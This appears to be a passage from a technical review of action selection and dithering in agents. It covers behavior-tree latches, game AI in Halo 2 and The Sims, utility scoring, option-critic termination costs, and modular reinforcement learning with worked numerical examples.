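| Tick | Reading | Below 20%? | Robot drives toward | Distance from charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | no | customer | 31 m |
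| 2 | 19.8% | yes | charger | 30 m |
| 3 | 20.1% | no | customer | 31 m |
| 4 | 19.9% | yes | charger | 30 m |
| 5 | 20.2% | no | customer | 31 m |
| 6 | 19.7% | yes | charger | 30 m |

This dithering ends after about 20 meters of driving, when the battery is so low that every reading is below 20%. The robot then reaches the charger with 18% left, and worse dithering begins, even if the sensor is perfectly accurate. The charger adds 0.5 points per tick. At 20.0% the condition fails and the robot sets off, but after one meter the battery is at 19.95% and the robot turns back. One more tick brings the battery to 20.4%, which is enough for nine meters before the robot turns back again. It repeats these two trips forever, so a customer ten meters away never gets the package.

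A purely reactive tree has no general protection against this. *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines a reactive controller as one that selects an action from its current input alone. A robot with such a controller must do the same thing at a reading of 20.1% whether it is heading to the charger or has just left it. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) likewise allows only special nodes with memory to keep information between ticks.

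A sequence with memory skips the children that have already succeeded. If the recharging sequence has memory, and "Recharge" returns success only at 80%, the robot checks the battery condition once and then keeps charging to 80%. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) describes the most common policy, in which the node clears its memory when it returns success or failure. The robot then checks the condition again.

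Memory in the wrong node locks a robot into its current task. If the root had memory too, it would skip the recharging branch until the delivery ended. A robot that set out with 21% charge for a customer 500 meters away would run out of power after 420 meters. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) therefore describes trees made only of memory nodes as of limited use.

Inconsistent terminology makes this mistake easier. In the textbook, an ordinary sequence rechecks its earlier children on every tick. In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), an ordinary sequence resumes at the child that was running, and only a "reactive sequence" rechecks the earlier ones. The same diagram can therefore describe a robot that keeps switching between actions or one that continues an action without rechecking its battery.

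Another solution is a latch with thresholds of 20% and 80%, which lets the robot drive 1,200 meters before it next turns back. The robot's location can sometimes replace the latch's stored bit. The condition "below 20%, or at the charger and below 80%" needs no memory, because being at the charger shows what the robot was doing. This condition ends the dithering at the charger, but the robot still dithers briefly on the way there.

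A designer can also set a minimum run time for each action. With a minimum of 10 ticks, the robot drives 10 meters toward the charger and may then turn around because of one high reading. With 60 ticks, it reaches the charger and gains 15 points. The right minimum depends on the distance to the charger. Any minimum also delays urgent interruptions unless the designer exempts them.

### Priority lists in Halo 2

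The 2004 shooter Halo 2 used a tree of about 50 behaviors to control its characters. Damian Isla, who programmed its AI, describes dithering as a problem to avoid "at all costs" in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005). In one familiar method, each behavior under a node supplied a number for its relevance, and the winner of the previous tick received a bonus. Isla considered this feasible with two or three behaviors but almost impossible to tune with twenty or more. Exact rules were especially hard to express, such as having a character keep fighting until the player arrives in a vehicle and then climb aboard.

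The developers made relevance a yes-or-no test instead, and mostly used prioritized lists. A character runs the first relevant behavior on the list, and a higher one can interrupt it on any later tick. The vehicle rule takes three entries:

1. If the player is in a vehicle, get in.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a vehicle.

The first entry is an "impulse", a trigger that refers to a behavior listed elsewhere. It lets one behavior appear at two places in the priority order, so the designer can make priorities depend on circumstances without calculating scores.

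The game handles events through the same competition between behaviors. When a leader dies, it adds an impulse to flee at a particular place in the other characters' trees for one or two seconds, rather than forcing them to flee. A character that is fighting may then run away, but one that is getting into the player's vehicle carries on, because that behavior ranks higher than fleeing.

A prioritized list gives no bonus to the previous winner, so persistence has to come from the relevance tests and from stored facts. Halo 2 stored these facts outside the tree. It recorded when a character last threw a grenade, so that the character would wait before throwing another. It also recorded failed searches for each target, so that a character could give up on one enemy and still search for others. This record of failed searches provides the check on progress that Redgrave and colleagues want in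 a selector.

Yes-or-no tests reduced the tuning but did not eliminate it. Isla calculates that three settings for each of 115 behaviors and 30 character types would require 10,350 numbers. The developers therefore let each type inherit most of its settings from a more general one. In Bryson's controller for Tyrrell's simulated world, a ranked list also needed far fewer numbers than a system of weights.

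### Scoring the options

Utility arbitration uses graded numbers, which Halo 2 dropped. Each action has several considerations, such as the distance to a target. A response curve converts each consideration into a value from 0 to 1, and the arbiter can multiply these values to get the action's score.

Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, describe a game in which a guard can patrol a warehouse, attack intruders or put out fires. A thief sets fire to the back door to lure the guard away, and the guard then sees the thief. Suppose the value for closeness falls linearly from 1 at 0 meters to 0 at 50 meters, and the value for the fire is the square root of the fraction of the door that is burning, so even a small fire gets a relatively high value.

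| Action | Considerations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | thief 10 m away (0.8), guard's health (0.9) | 0.72 |
| Put out the fire | fire 10 m away (0.8), 64% of the door burning (0.8) | 0.64 |
| Patrol | fixed value | 0.20 |

An arbiter that takes the top score makes the guard attack. If the thief backs off to 15 meters, the attack score drops to 0.63 and the guard turns to the fire. By stepping back and forth, the thief can stop the guard from doing either. Adding 0.1 to the current action's score prevents this. A guard who is already attacking continues at 15 meters with a score of 0.73, and one already fighting the fire continues with 0.74 when the thief comes back to 10 meters.

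Multiplying the values means that a single consideration can rule out an action. For example, if the thief is more than 50 meters away, the guard's score for attacking is zero. But multiplication also lowers the scores of actions with many considerations. Three values of 0.9 give a score of 0.73, while six give 0.53, so the guard may neglect an action only because the designer gave it more considerations. Taking the nth root of the product of n values removes this bias.

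Some arbiters choose at random among the best options, which makes a character less predictable. If the chances are proportional to the top two scores, the guard has a 53% chance of attacking and a 47% chance of fighting the fire. If the arbiter drew again on every tick, at 30 ticks per second, the guard would switch actions about 15 times a second. An arbiter that chooses at random therefore needs a rule that makes each choice last.

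### Advertisements in The Sims

In The Sims, a game about running a household, each choice lasts because it starts a whole procedure. Forbus and Wright (2001) explain in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* that every object has a set of behaviors, with "advertisements" for the needs each one satisfies. A Sim that the player isn't directing compares the available behaviors, picks the one that would make it happiest at that moment, and runs the object's procedure for that behavior.

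An early design document shows how the scoring worked. Doornbos (1997), in *"Find Best Action" Primitive*, calculates a Sim's happiness with and without the advertised benefits and takes the difference. Each need counts only up to a cutoff, so food has no value to a Sim that is full enough. Distance then reduces the score:

attenuated score = score / (attenuation × distance + 1)

Suppose a Sim has a food level of 30 and a fun level of 0, each with a cutoff of 50, and every point below the cutoff counts equally. A refrigerator advertises 40 points of food, but only 20 of them count. A television advertises 30 points of fun, all of which count, so it would win if distance did not matter. With an attenuation of 0.1, the refrigerator two tiles away scores 20/1.2, or 16.7, and the television ten tiles away scores 30/2, or 15, so the Sim goes to the refrigerator.

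Doornbos foresaw a form of lock-in. If the program didn't record failures, a failed interaction would keep its score, and the Sim would probably choose it over and over.

Forbus and Wright produced another form of lock-in with the Joy Booth, an object that strongly advertised company, fun and a better mood. With early versions, Sims used the booth until they collapsed. Even after tuning, they missed sleep and neglected their friends to use it. The booth kept winning each new choice because its advertisements were too large in the common currency, so this lock-in did not require a bonus for the current action.

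Will Wright, the game's lead designer, later described the opposite problem. According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, early Sims looked after themselves better than most players could, so the developers made each Sim choose at random among its top priorities. Some Sims wandered off before eating the cereal they had just poured. Games are weak evidence about which selector works best, because designers may choose a worse one to make the game more fun.

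### Flexible latching

An ordinary latch can waste time when something interrupts the agent. A monkey that needs only five more seconds of grooming may lose its partner and then spend five minutes pursuing another. In *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2008) call the ordinary version a strict latch and credit Hagen Lehmann with noticing that it seemed wrong for models of monkeys.

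Their flexible latch adds a third threshold between the other two. If the agent is interrupted while its level is above this middle threshold, it treats the need as satisfied and chooses again. If its level is below the threshold, it continues to pursue the same need.

In 2010 Rohlfshagen and Bryson published fuller tests with five simulated agents in a world of 600 by 600 pixels. Eating and drinking shared the top priority, followed by grooming, and the agents explored when they had no other need. The level of each need fell by 0.1 per step, and satisfying it added 1.1. Food and water were as far apart as possible. Rohlfshagen and Bryson measured efficiency by counting how many of 5,000 steps an agent spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, rather than traveling to eat, drink or groom.

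Without a latch, the agents dithered between food and water. They took 886 useful steps and never groomed or explored. A latch of 10 units, which kept them eating or drinking until they were 10 units above the starting threshold, raised the total only to 903. Ten units last 100 steps, but a walk across this world can take 212. A latch of 50 units gave 2,824 useful steps, and one of 100 gave 3,498.

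The researchers then interrupted each behavior a set number of times and made the agent go to a different source if it wanted to continue. With a latch of 100 units, the useful steps were:

| Interruptions per behavior | Strict latch | Flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 3,498 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 3,195 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 2,906 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 2,666 |

With five interruptions, agents with the strict latch never explored, while those with the flexible latch explored for 1,222 steps. These figures are for the best setting of the middle threshold, which was equal to the lowest threshold. A designer can therefore leave out the middle threshold and have the agent reconsider after every interruption.

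In a harsher test, the agents started to eat or drink only at a level of 40 and stopped at 45. With two interruptions per behavior, strict agents spent an average of 4,551 of the 5,000 steps dead, compared with 861 for flexible agents. When a dangerously low level of one need could also interrupt the other, the flexible agents' average fell to 417 steps. With only one interruption per behavior, however, this extra rule raised their average from 0 to 60.

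The controlled test favored the flexible latch because an interrupted agent always had to walk to another source. If the food were still within reach after a short pause, giving up the meal could waste the walk to it. A second simulation placed sources at random and let them run out. With a latch of 100 units, the flexible latch still produced more useful steps (2,697 versus 2,131), but with a latch of 10 the difference was not significant. Rohlfshagen and Bryson warn that more goals mean more interruptions, so they recommend using few goals at the top level.

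### ERGo and rising activation

Gaudl and Bryson introduced ERGo in 2014. Unlike a latch, it compares goals with one another. It draws on research suggesting that activity in the basal ganglia rises steadily while an animal pursues a goal and drops when the animal reaches it. Gaudl and Bryson attribute this pattern to dopamine cells.

In ERGo, the goal with the highest activation controls the agent, and activation changes as follows:

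- A waiting goal gains a fixed amount i per step.
- The current goal gains i × μ, where μ is usually between 1 and 2.
- An urgent goal has its whole activation multiplied by μ at every step.
- A completed goal drops back to its starting level, after a delay that depends on its "stickiness".

With i at 1 and μ at 1.5, a current goal at 20 moves further ahead of any waiting goal at every step, which helps it persist. An urgent goal that starts at 4 overtakes it on the fifth step, but one that has just dropped back to 1 takes nine steps. The agent therefore responds more slowly to a need it has recently satisfied, even in an emergency.

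This mechanism could help the warehouse guard. In Gaudl and Bryson's example, the guard fights the thief for so long that the game discards the fire signal, and the guard returns to patrolling while the door burns. In ERGo, the goal of putting out the fire keeps gaining activation during the fight. But this activation, like Lorenz's reservoirs, measures how long a goal has waited, not how great the need is. That flaw hurt Lorenz's model in Tyrrell's test, and ERGo relies on urgency signals and the surrounding plan to correct it.

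Gaudl and Bryson tested ERGo in a world like the earlier one, with thresholds of 40 and 44.5. All the agents survived when they weren't interrupted. With interruptions, most agents with strict latches died, and ERGo agents died less often than those with flexible latches. ERGo agents also explored more but groomed less. The latch in this test held only 45 steps of reserve, and Gaudl and Bryson concede that a different latch size or lower threshold might have closed the gap. The result supports ERGo as a whole in a harsh world, but doesn't show how much the rising activation contributes compared with the urgency signals.

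### Modular trees that make no progress

Designers value behavior trees because they can change one part without rewriting the rest. A finite-state machine with N states has N(N − 1) possible transitions between different states, or 90 for ten states. In a behavior tree, each branch returns only success, failure or running to the node above. Biggar and colleagues define a module as a group of nodes with a fixed interface to everything outside it, and prove that the modules of a tree built from sequences and fallbacks are exactly its subtrees. They also prove that changing a module has no wider effects than changing a single action. An engineer who has verified a tree can therefore replace one branch and check only the replacement.

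This result does not guarantee that the robot will finish anything. Each branch of the delivery robot's tree works correctly by itself: one raises the battery to 20%, and the other would reach the customer if nothing interrupted it. Together they send the robot on endless trips of at most nine meters. Biggar and colleagues verify trees with linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express the requirement that every package eventually arrives, but an engineer has to state that requirement and prove that the tree meets it.

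In *Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, Sprague and Ögren (2021) gave sufficient conditions for a tree to reach its goal when its branches do not take over from one another in a cycle. Their 2023 theorem allows cycles if the designer has some other reason to know that the robot will leave them in finite time. It also assumes that each branch can reach its own goal from a certain range of starting conditions.

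Their example is a robot lawnmower that keeps returning to its charger but eventually finishes the lawn. The grass stays cut between trips, so each trip builds on the last. The delivery robot's progress is its distance from the charger, so it loses all of that progress when it goes back to charge. If it charges to 80% before leaving, it can complete a delivery to a customer 60 meters away in one trip.

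### Trees written by language models

Since designers find it hard to foresee such interactions, it matters who or what writes the tree. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) describes a shift from trees that experts build by hand to trees that language models generate, and extends the method to models that also take images. *BTGenBot-2* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) presents a small, one-billion-parameter model that turns a written task and a list of a robot's basic actions into an executable tree. Its benchmark has 52 navigation and manipulation tasks. Completing a task is a different challenge from dividing time among ongoing goals, such as guarding a building and staying charged.

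*Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf, 2026) describes tests of open-ended behaviors on Pepper, a humanoid robot. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs in Playful, a language whose scripts form behavior trees. In Playful, actions compete only if they need the same part of the robot, such as its head, and their priorities can change as the robot runs. One program made Pepper greet visitors and go to its charger when its battery was low. The instructions did not specify when the robot should stop charging.

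An expert had written eight guidelines for the agent, including one on oscillation, which warns that the robot switches abruptly when one priority overtakes another. The agent produced working programs with and without the guidelines. Without them, it split the decision logic equally between the readable script and the underlying Python code. With them, it put four times as much in the script as in the Python code. A second program, for a robot that guards a location, reused 61% of the greeter's Python code with the guidelines and 15% without them. Berenz and colleagues measured the structure of the programs but not how often the robot switched, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guideline on oscillation reduced dithering.

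### Fixed order, shared scores and the basal ganglia

A behavior tree with a fixed order needs no common currency. To add a branch for putting out fires, the designer only has to decide where it ranks. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, notes that most behavior-based robots use such an order for simplicity. Utility arbitration is closer to the basal ganglia model because it compares options by a single number and goes wrong when the numbers are badly calibrated, as with the Joy Booth.

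Taking the top score makes the guard attack at full strength, however small the lead. With the same scores as its saliences, the standard dopamine level and no thalamic loop, the 2001 basal ganglia circuit releases attacking at 56% of full strength and firefighting at 10%. Adding 0.2 to the salience of attacking, as the loop might if the guard were already attacking, releases attacking fully and blocks firefighting. The loop therefore favors the current action, as the utility system's bonus does, and also keeps the circuit from partly releasing both actions.

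In the extended basal ganglia model, every selected action receives feedback through the loop, which helps it persist. In a behavior tree, an action persists only if the designer adds memory, a latch or a minimum run time. The designer can therefore give charging a wide latch and stopping for a pedestrian none, but can also easily forget to add persistence where it is needed. The difference is smaller in practice, because Girard and colleagues also set each action's feedback weight by hand in their Lego robot.

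## Learned options and competing reward modules in reinforcement learning

Designers of behavior trees and utility systems write every score, latch and minimum run time by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns such settings from the rewards it receives for its actions. It can learn when to stop one behavior and start another, or it can contain several modules that each learn from a separate reward.

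### Values, policies and options

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is five steps away has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. This value can serve as the action's salience, which makes expected reward the common currency for comparing actions.

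An option is a behavior that can last for many steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, developed the idea as a way to learn and plan over longer stretches of time. Every option has three parts:

- a set of states in which it can start
- a policy for acting while it runs
- a termination function β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

When an option stops, a selector picks the next one. The delivery robot's charging behavior would be an option that starts when the battery is below 20% and stops at 80%, although the designer set both thresholds.

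*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) presents a method that learns the policies and termination functions of options together. Its "critic" estimates values from the agent's rewards, and these estimates guide slower changes to the options.

### Why learned options stop at every step

Option-critic adjusts each termination function in the direction that increases the total expected reward, J. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, write this direction as

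∂J/∂θ = −γ E[(∂β/∂θ) A(s′, o)]

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

where θ stands for the parameters of the termination function, o is the current option, s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and E is an average over its experience. V(s′) is the value of letting the selector choose again. If continuing is worth more than choosing again, A is positive and the update makes stopping less likely. If A is negative, stopping becomes more likely.

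The push to stop an option and the push to continue it are far from equal. Suppose eating has a value of 0.60 and drinking 0.59, and the selector picks the better option 95% of the time. The value of choosing again, V, is then 0.5995. The current option's advantage over choosing again, A, is 0.0005 for eating and −0.0095 for drinking, so the push to stop drinking is 19 times as strong as the push to continue eating. If the selector always picks the better option, V equals the highest value, A is never positive, and no update can make stopping less likely. Estimates fluctuate during learning, so nearly every option's estimated value drops below another's at some point, and each time its probability of stopping rises.

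An agent loses no reward by stopping an option, because the selector can immediately pick the same one again. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains more generally that options tend to disappear because an agent can solve any task of this kind optimally by choosing single actions. When Harb and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward alone, the probability of stopping an option quickly rose to 100%.

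### A charge for stopping

Harb and colleagues' remedy was a deliberation cost, η, which the agent pays whenever an option stops. They justified it by the computation that a new choice requires. The charge changes the termination gradient by replacing A with A + η. The update then favors stopping only if

V(s′) − Q(s′, o) > η

If the selector always picks the best option, a rival must be worth at least η more than the current option to replace it. Setting η = 0.15 gives the same margin as in the hunger and thirst example, but applied to expected rewards instead of current needs. If drinking was worth 0.59 and eating 0.60, an agent that was already drinking would continue, and would switch only when eating was worth more than 0.74.

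The simpler of two versions considers only the immediate charge. Its scores on four games were:

| Cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty for switching options helped in every game. In Amidar, where the player moves around a grid of corridors, the agent kept the same option along a corridor and mostly ended it at intersections, where it could choose a new direction.

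The other version also counts the penalties the agent expects to receive later. It reached the highest Asterix score of any setting, 8,700 at η = 0.025, but scored only 2,450 at 0.03, and it scored zero in Hero at 0.005. Harb and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An ordinary learning agent without options had scored higher than the η = 0.02 agent in every game except Amidar, although its games began from different positions. These results show that a margin can repair option-critic, but not that agents with options perform better than agents without them.

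### Evidence against learned stopping

Option-critic's best-known result is that agents with more options reach their goal faster. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether this benefit comes from behaviors that last longer. They used Four Rooms, the maze where option-critic made its debut, which has 104 cells and a goal in one doorway. They compared learned stopping with a rule that forces every option to stop after one step. They also tried the forced rule with 10% random actions inside the options during training. Each step cost the agent one point, and the table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 350 training runs, with attempts cut off at 1,000:

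| Options | Learned stopping | Forced stopping | Forced stopping, random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helped equally in the first two columns, although the agents in the second had no behavior that lasted longer than one step. In the third column, one option was enough, and adding more made the agent perform worse.

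Liu and Jing trace the failure to the policies inside the options. The original settings multiply each update by 250. With four equally likely actions, an estimated advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of the chosen action from 25% to 71%, and one of 0.032 raises it to 99.9%. The agent then almost never tries the others, so it doesn't discover its mistake. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis".

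In one version of the maze, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in 59% of the states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But all eight options were wrong in only 4% of the states, so having more options made it more likely that at least one would work. Even so, with eight options, the selector picked a bad one in 43% of the states when a good one was available.

The paper also proves that learned stopping can cause lock-in. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, while a poor one always gives 0.5. If the agent tries the good option twice, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it gets nothing both times and estimates the option's value at 0. The selector adds a bonus for rarely tried options, so it would eventually pick the good option again, but the termination function uses the estimates without the bonus. It compares 0.5 with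 0 and keeps the poor option running, so the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. Forced stopping avoids this, but in other cases learned stopping keeps the agent from trying an option that really is worse.

When the agent received a reward only at the goal, however, learned stopping reduced the number of steps during late training by 12% to 24% with two options. It made little difference with four options and increased the number of steps by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing see this reversal as evidence that learned stopping interferes with exploration, which matters more when there are more options.

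### Learning the switching cost

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, argue that a fixed cost is too crude, because an agent should hold on to a behavior only where giving it up would lose something. Their method learns a separate cost for each option in each state, aiming at

target cost = max(0, Q(current option) − Q(best other option))

If eating has a value of 0.60 and drinking 0.40, the penalty for leaving eating is 0.20. If the values are swapped, the penalty is zero. The agent can't learn this penalty by maximizing its reward, because a penalty always reduces the total, so the best penalty would be zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the penalty separately to match the target.

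They tested the method in Four Rooms with four options and ten training runs for each setting:

| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Changes of option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.41 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.15 |
| Cost that depends on duration | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.02 |
| Learned cost | 19.1 | 3.0 | 4.95 |

The agent with the longest-lasting options took by far the longest routes, which looks like lock-in. The agent with the learned cost took the shortest routes and was only moderately persistent.

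In Pinball, the agent steers a rolling ball around obstacles. After 250 episodes, the researchers moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with the learned cost, compared with 18% with a fixed cost and 15% with the cost that depends on duration. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points.

### Where the two papers conflict

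Ammoura and colleagues attribute their shorter routes to useful persistence, while Liu and Jing find that option-critic keeps its gains even when no option lasts longer than one step. Liu and Jing also call deliberation costs stopgaps, because these costs limit the drift toward constant stopping without removing its cause. But their proofs cover only stopping rules that maximize reward, so a rule with a different objective could still help.

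Suppose the selector always picks the option with the highest value and the learned cost exactly matches the target given by its formula. The agent then continues its current option while that option is the best and stops as soon as another is better. An agent with the same values that stopped and chose again at every step would run the same options at the same times. The learned cost makes options last longer, but unlike a fixed cost, it adds no hysteresis, because it doesn't keep an option going after another has overtaken it in value.

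Any real benefit must therefore come from another source, such as the charge's effect on learning, random choices by the selector, or a cost estimate that lags behind the values. Ammoura and colleagues list this lag as a limitation of their method.

Their experiments can't separate these explanations because they include neither an agent that always stops nor one that explores more within its options. The agent without a cost comes close to always stopping, at 1.5 steps per option. Its routes were longer by a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive with ten runs. Adding Liu and Jing's two controls would show whether the learned cost still helps once the options work.

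Persistence has little benefit in either maze because changing options takes no time, as when food and water are side by side. Even with a walk between them, accurate values would largely prevent dithering, since the value of setting out for the water already includes the time it takes to get there and back. A margin in favor of the current option is more useful when the values are noisy or when choosing uses a lot of resources, such as computation. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, applies option-critic to switching between the expert networks inside a larger model.

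### Modules with separate rewards

All the options above serve one reward. If an agent has several needs, its designer can instead give each need a module that learns only from its own reward. The agent must then combine what the modules have learned.

Mark Humphrys developed W-learning for this purpose in the 1990s. Humphrys, in *W-learning*, took from Brooks the idea of several controllers in one robot, each able to run it alone, and had them compete openly for control. Each module learns Q-values for its own reward. It also learns a W-value, which is the reward it loses when another module is in control:

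W = Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

Here a is the module's preferred action, r is the reward it actually received, and b ranges over the actions possible in the next state s′. The module with the highest W controls the robot. Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that ordinary learning agents discard their action values after using them to find the best action, although these values also show which actions a module can give up with little loss.

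Suppose an animal can walk to food, which lies in the sun, or to water in the shade:

| Module | Value of walking to food | Value of walking to water | Loss if the other action wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Drinking | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.5 | |

An arbiter that follows either the highest single value or the highest sum sends the animal to the food. W-learning sends it to the water, because the drinking module would lose the most value if its action were not chosen. Humphrys calls this strategy "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness" and expected it to work better than either alternative. It protects a need that the others would outweigh, but the total value is lower.

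W-learning doesn't examine every combination of modules and actions. Humphrys explains in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that modules that don't share the same actions can learn how bad another module's choice is only from experience. The W-values therefore depend partly on which modules have been in control.

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed a more cooperative method, Q-decomposition, in 2003. Each module sends the arbiter its value for every possible action, and the arbiter picks the action with the highest sum, which in the table is walking to the food. Adding values lets the arbiter find compromises, as in Tyrrell's free-flow hierarchy. But the sum is only meaningful if the modules' values are based on realistic assumptions about what the agent will do next.

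### The agent that never leaves the center

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that unrealistic assumptions can make such an agent stand still forever. A three-armed maze, similar to one of the paper's examples, illustrates how. The agent starts at the center, and each arm has a goal worth 1 at the same distance d. Each goal has its own module, and the discount factor is 0.9.

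Each module calculates its values as if the agent will head straight for its goal from the next step on. Staying at the center delays each goal by one step, so each module scores it at 0.9 × 0.9^d. If the agent enters the left arm, it is on the direct route to the left goal, which keeps its full value of 0.9^d. The other two goals are now a step farther away, and the agent has also used up a step, so each is worth 0.81 × 0.9^d. In units of 0.9^d, the arbiter receives these values:

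| Module | Stay | Enter the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Left goal | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Middle goal | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Right goal | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 2.70 | 2.62 |

The other two arms also score 2.62, so the agent stays. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stays again and never reaches any goal. The sum for staying is wrong because it adds up values that the agent could collect only by walking down all three arms at once.

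In this deadlock, staying scores higher than any other action. A random push therefore doesn't help, as it would for Buridan's ass, whose options are tied. When the agent is one step into the left arm, returning to the center scores 2.70 and continuing scores 2.57, so it turns back. It keeps going only if it is pushed at least four steps into the arm. With two arms there is no deadlock, since entering one scores 1.81 and staying scores 1.80. A designer could therefore build an agent that works with two modules and freezes when a third is added.

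With three arms, the agent stays if 3γ > 1 + 2γ², which is true for every discount factor γ between 0.5 and 1. At a factor of 0.4 it moves, because moving scores 1.32 and staying 1.20. But a goal five steps away would then be worth only 0.01, compared with 0.59 at a factor of 0.9, and a little noise could hide it.

Laroche and colleagues also show that an agent can't get stuck in this way if no action is worse for a module than losing a turn. This condition holds for some scheduling problems, where work on one task delays the others without undoing them, but not for navigation, where approaching one goal often means moving away from another.

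### Learning from what the agent actually does

The modules go wrong because of how they learn. In Q-learning, a module updates its value toward

r + γ max Q(s′, b)

which assumes that the agent will take the module's favorite action next. In Sarsa, another standard learning rule, the module updates toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. The values then describe the joint policy, the one that results from all the modules together.

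Suppose the joint policy visits the left, middle and right arms in that order, and each goal is five steps from the center. The agent reaches the goals after 5, 15 and 25 steps. Staying for one step first would delay each of them by one:

| Module | Stay for one step | Enter the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Left goal | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Middle goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Right goal | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 0.87 |

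The agent now chooses to enter the arm. The modules' estimates are no longer based on each module having sole control of the agent, so their sum is the reward the agent will actually get.

Laroche and colleagues call values based on the joint policy "empathic" and those from the first maze table "egocentric". They prove that empathic learning leads to an optimal policy for the whole agent if every module observes the full state. The egocentric arbiter adds each module's maximum, while the empathic one finds the maximum of the sum, as a single agent with the combined reward would. The proof no longer applies if each module observes only the part of the state relevant to its own reward, which is often the reason for having modules. In the maze, for example, the module for the right goal can't predict when the agent will arrive unless it observes which other goals remain.

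They tested the methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. Each possible fruit had its own module, which observed only the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there. With egocentric values and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it was nearly optimal, but small random errors in the rewards made it perform much worse. The empathic agent was also nearly optimal at 0.9, although the proof didn't cover modules that observe so little. It outperformed the egocentric agent even when the variance of the noise in its own rewards was 100 times larger.

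A third kind of module assumed that the agent would act at random in future. This prevented the deadlock but made the agent too cautious around ghosts, since an agent moving at random near a ghost often runs into it. The agent rarely ate all the fruit.

### Agents with several selves

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of an agent with four bodily needs. The agent moved around a grid with one resource concentrated in each corner. The level of each need fell steadily, and the agent had to keep all four close to 5. One version had a separate learning network for each need and an arbiter that added the networks' values. The other had a single network of the same total size that learned from one combined reward.

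The single network needed a long period of random actions at the start to learn well, but the modular agent matched or outperformed the best single networks with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions help the others explore, so that when the food module takes the agent to a new corner, the water module learns what is there.

Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level neither agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three needs steady, but the single-network agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. This result depends partly on how the combined reward was calculated. The single-network agent's total drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all deviations, and its reward was any reduction in that drive. With one need stuck 15 units too high, correcting a deviation of 1 in another need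 earned a reward of only about 0.002, compared with 1 in the modular agent. A combined reward that added the separate drives would not have shrunk in this way, so the test doesn't show that all single-network agents are this fragile.

The modules used Q-learning, so each learned values as if the agent would follow that module's preferences, yet the agent didn't freeze. One reason may be the discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers had chosen because it suited the single network. With that discount factor, staying and moving have equal value in the three-armed maze. A test at 0.9 would show whether the modular agent still does better.

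*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller study by the same group, used a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better when their surroundings changed. They also remained better at balancing their needs as the number of needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of such models, distinguishes them by the competition between needs when the agent selects an action. In the single network, the reward formula sets the needs' relative importance before learning begins.

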